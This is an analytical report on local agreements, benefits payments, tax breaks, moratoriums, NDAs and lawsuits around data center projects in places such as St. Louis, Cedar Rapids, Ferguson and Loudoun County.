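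St. Louis negotiated terms for a data center next to the Armory, a historic building in Midtown. The developer will pay $30 per square foot, or about $15 million, into a city fund for projects such as a greenway and home weatherization, according to the City of St. Louis. The developer also will not seek local tax abatements. A separate city permit requires the data center to use closed-loop cooling with air-cooled chillers and to get half its energy from renewable sources within five years. If the operator breaks these conditions and does not correct the problem, the city can revoke the building's occupancy permit.

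The city expects $27.4 million in tax revenue for itself and $33.4 million for its public schools in the first year, together about four times the $15 million payment. The penalties for missing the targets are small by comparison. The developer owes $1.5 million if annual tax revenue falls $10 million short of the projection, and $100,000 if the site has 50 jobs instead of the required 100. The power to revoke the occupancy permit is therefore a stronger protection, but it applies only to the permit's conditions.

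The Federation of American Scientists compared ten agreements with developers, including the St. Louis terms. The table shows six of them.

| Place | Developer's payments | Concessions to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lancaster, Pennsylvania | About $20 million | No tax break in the agreement |
| St. Louis, Missouri | About $15 million | No local tax abatement |
| Cedar Rapids, Iowa | $18 million | 70% property tax rebate for 20 years |
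| Festus, Missouri | $45 million | Equipment tax abatement for 25 years, starting at 100% |
| Warrenton, Missouri | About $79 million | 75% off most equipment taxes for at least 15 years |
| Frederick County, Maryland | More than $110 million | Zoning rules frozen during construction |

A developer's payment to a community can be large and still be much smaller than its tax break. The rebate in Cedar Rapids is worth an estimated $529 million, and the developer pays the community fund about 3 cents for every dollar of it. The federation argues that such a fund should at least equal the tax the city gives up. Cedar Rapids could reply that it still expects to keep several hundred million dollars that it would not have received if the developer had gone elsewhere.

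Vague terms are another problem. Pima County's agreement lists specific sums but leaves the payments to the developer's discretion. Lancaster's sets no decibel limit and restricts noise complaints to one every two years. It is much stricter about water, limiting use to 20,000 gallons a day, and a bank guarantee secures its payments. Promises about what happens when a data center closes are largely untested, and several people the federation interviewed did not know of any that had shut down.

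### Whether better terms have changed a vote

The clearest case is Ferguson, where the city council approved a $1.8 billion data center by 4 to 3 in September, over residents' objections. The proposal had stalled in May, and the developer returned with a revised deal, according to *Ferguson approves $1.8 billion data center project* (Brown, 2026). The new terms may have secured the approval, but the margin was so narrow that one member changing their mind for other reasons could also explain it. The deal includes up to $1.5 billion in tax incentives for the developer.

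In St. Louis, better terms probably made it possible to approve a $3 billion data center without reversing an earlier vote. The Board of Public Service was due to consider the project on March 31, but Mayor Cara Spencer asked for a delay, according to KBIA's *St. Louis delays vote on Armory data center project* (2026). Officials spent about a month strengthening the conditions before the board unanimously approved the permit. The board is an administrative body, so its members did not face voters. The developer had started from a weak position. Government Technology reported that a consultant for the project had told residents, "I understand there's really no trust between us and the community."

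Elsewhere, the prospect of an agreement has not prevented restrictions. In October, people in McLean County, Illinois, were debating a developer's proposed community benefits agreement, which some called a tool of trust and others an empty promise (Howell, 2026, *What a data center developer's community benefits agreement could mean*). The next month, the council in Bloomington, the county seat, unanimously extended its moratorium by two years.

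Some critics doubt that any benefits package could be large enough. Tech Policy Press's *Community benefits from a hyperscale data center are a mighty tall order* argues that companies should pay their taxes before they offer benefits. The terms in St. Louis largely meet this objection at the local level, but those in Cedar Rapids and Festus do not.

### Pledges on electricity costs and local spending

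Amazon promises to pay the full cost of serving its data centers, including new transmission lines and substations. It says it has supported this principle in rate cases in Indiana, Missouri, Ohio, Oregon and Virginia, and that its contracts with utilities include minimum charges. Such contracts, like the special tariffs that regulators impose, do not keep a data center from raising the regional price of capacity.

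A credit on household bills would be easier for residents to see. Barkin and colleagues report that developers have begun offering such credits, but their example is from Australia. AirTrunk, a data center company, proposed a community package worth A$37 million, or 1% of the cost of its A$3.7 billion project in New South Wales.

In October, Amazon announced Built Together, a program that will spend more than $1 billion over five years in communities with its data centers. *Amazon's answer to data center backlash* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the money will pay for community college, job training and home energy upgrades. The program averages about $200 million a year across all these communities, and its five-year total is 2 or 3% of the cost of a single 1 GW site. It could still matter a great deal to a small college. But tuition grants do little for residents worried about noise, and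 a company can cut a voluntary program more easily than a payment required by contract.

### Ending confidentiality agreements

The largest companies have changed their position on nondisclosure agreements with local governments within a year. Microsoft announced in March that it would stop using them, the first major tech company to do so, according to Bisnow's *Tech Giants Have Long Kept Data Center Deals Secret*. Amazon Web Services followed on October 2, according to WSOC-TV's *Amazon ends data center NDAs with government agencies* (2026). *Hyperscalers allow more scrutiny of controversial data center plans* (Cooter, 2026) reported that by October 23, Google had also stopped and Meta was reviewing its practice.

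Dropping nondisclosure agreements with governments is probably the easiest concession developers can make, and it removes a complaint shared by opponents of all parties. It may do little to reveal what existing agreements keep secret. Amazon's 2023 agreement with Pima County barred officials from revealing even that they were discussing a project. As of early October, Amazon had not said whether it would release governments from agreements already signed, according to Novaknown's *Amazon Drops Government NDAs After Keeping County Data-Center Talks Secret* (2026).

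WSB-TV's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google pledge more transparency on data center* (2026) reported in November that a Google agreement with a water authority in Douglas County, Georgia, had page after page of redactions. The companies' transparency pledges do not bind the independent developers who often find a site and negotiate with the county before a hyperscaler becomes the tenant.

### Lawsuits and lobbying

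Developers' lawsuits against moratoriums have had mixed results, as in Chatham County, Hill County and Nashville. A lawsuit can also overcome an outright refusal. According to *Data Center Opposition Playbook*, an anonymous campaign website, the board in Saline Township, Michigan, voted 4 to 1 against a $16 billion project for OpenAI and Oracle, but construction began after a lawsuit. The township settled instead of risking a trial. Developers who sue mainly risk delay and lasting hostility from a community whose cooperation they will need again when they want to expand.

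Companies are also trying to persuade the public. Shannon Kellogg of Amazon Web Services argued in July that calls for moratoriums often reflect broader worries about affordability and growth (Lexington Institute, *Shannon Kellogg Full Transcript 7.31.26*, 2026). In October, Matt Garman, the company's head, compared data centers to the interstate highways in *The race our nation can't afford to lose* (2026). The comparison supports the case for national infrastructure, but the public paid for the highways and owns them.

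It is unclear how much the industry spends to fight local restrictions. Federal lobbying reports give a total for each client without breaking it down by issue, and many towns do not require lobbyists to register. Political groups funded by the AI industry also campaign on AI regulation in general, so their election spending is a poor measure of what companies spend on data center disputes.

### What companies tell investors

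Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors on July 30 that Amazon Web Services had grown at its fastest rate in 18 quarters and that customers wanted more computing power than its data centers could supply, Thomas reported. Amazon expected the shortage to last well into 2027. Amazon therefore loses sales when a campus is delayed, which helps explain why it will pay for private power plants and local benefits.

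Amazon's public warning was more dramatic. Garman said in October that the backlash threatened the country's lead in AI (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon pledges $1B to data center communities*). The two statements are compatible, because opposition can threaten future construction while current sales grow quickly. But Garman was also trying to persuade communities to accept data centers, so he had reason to stress the danger.

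In an October 2025 securities filing, Microsoft told investors that community opposition, local moratoriums and "hyper-local dissent" could delay its infrastructure. The filing suggests that Microsoft took opposition seriously, but companies list many risks that never materialize, and the filing does not show how much capacity Microsoft expected to lose.

### Amazon's agreement with Loudoun County

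Amazon gave up one of its most disputed projects on October 21. George Washington University had announced in February that it had sold its campus in Ashburn, Virginia, without naming the buyer. In March, the student newspaper reported that Amazon had bought it for $427 million. By August, Amazon had filed plans for four data centers there, which residents and officials opposed, according to WTOP News' *‘Concrete jungle’* (2026).

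Under the agreement with Loudoun County, Amazon will withdraw those plans and take no legal action to build data centers on the property. It will give the county about 25 acres, worth about $65 million, for an arts center and an indoor sports facility, and contribute $5 million to affordable housing, according to *Amazon abandons $427 million GW campus data center plan* (Hong, 2026). Amazon and the county will seek to rezone the rest of the campus for mixed use, mainly housing. A photo caption in the article says Amazon will not complete the purchase, but the land donation indicates it is keeping the property.

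Amazon is giving up land and money worth about $70 million, or 16% of the purchase price. It also loses the chance to build data centers on this property, which is in the world's largest data center cluster. It may still recover much of its investment by selling or developing the remaining land. According to Alnwick (2026), in *Amazon drops plans for data centers on former George Washington University campus*, the agreement lets both sides avoid a long legal battle. County Chair Phyllis Randall expects the rezoning to take about a year even on a fast track. The agreement covers only this property, and the county already has about 233 data center buildings.
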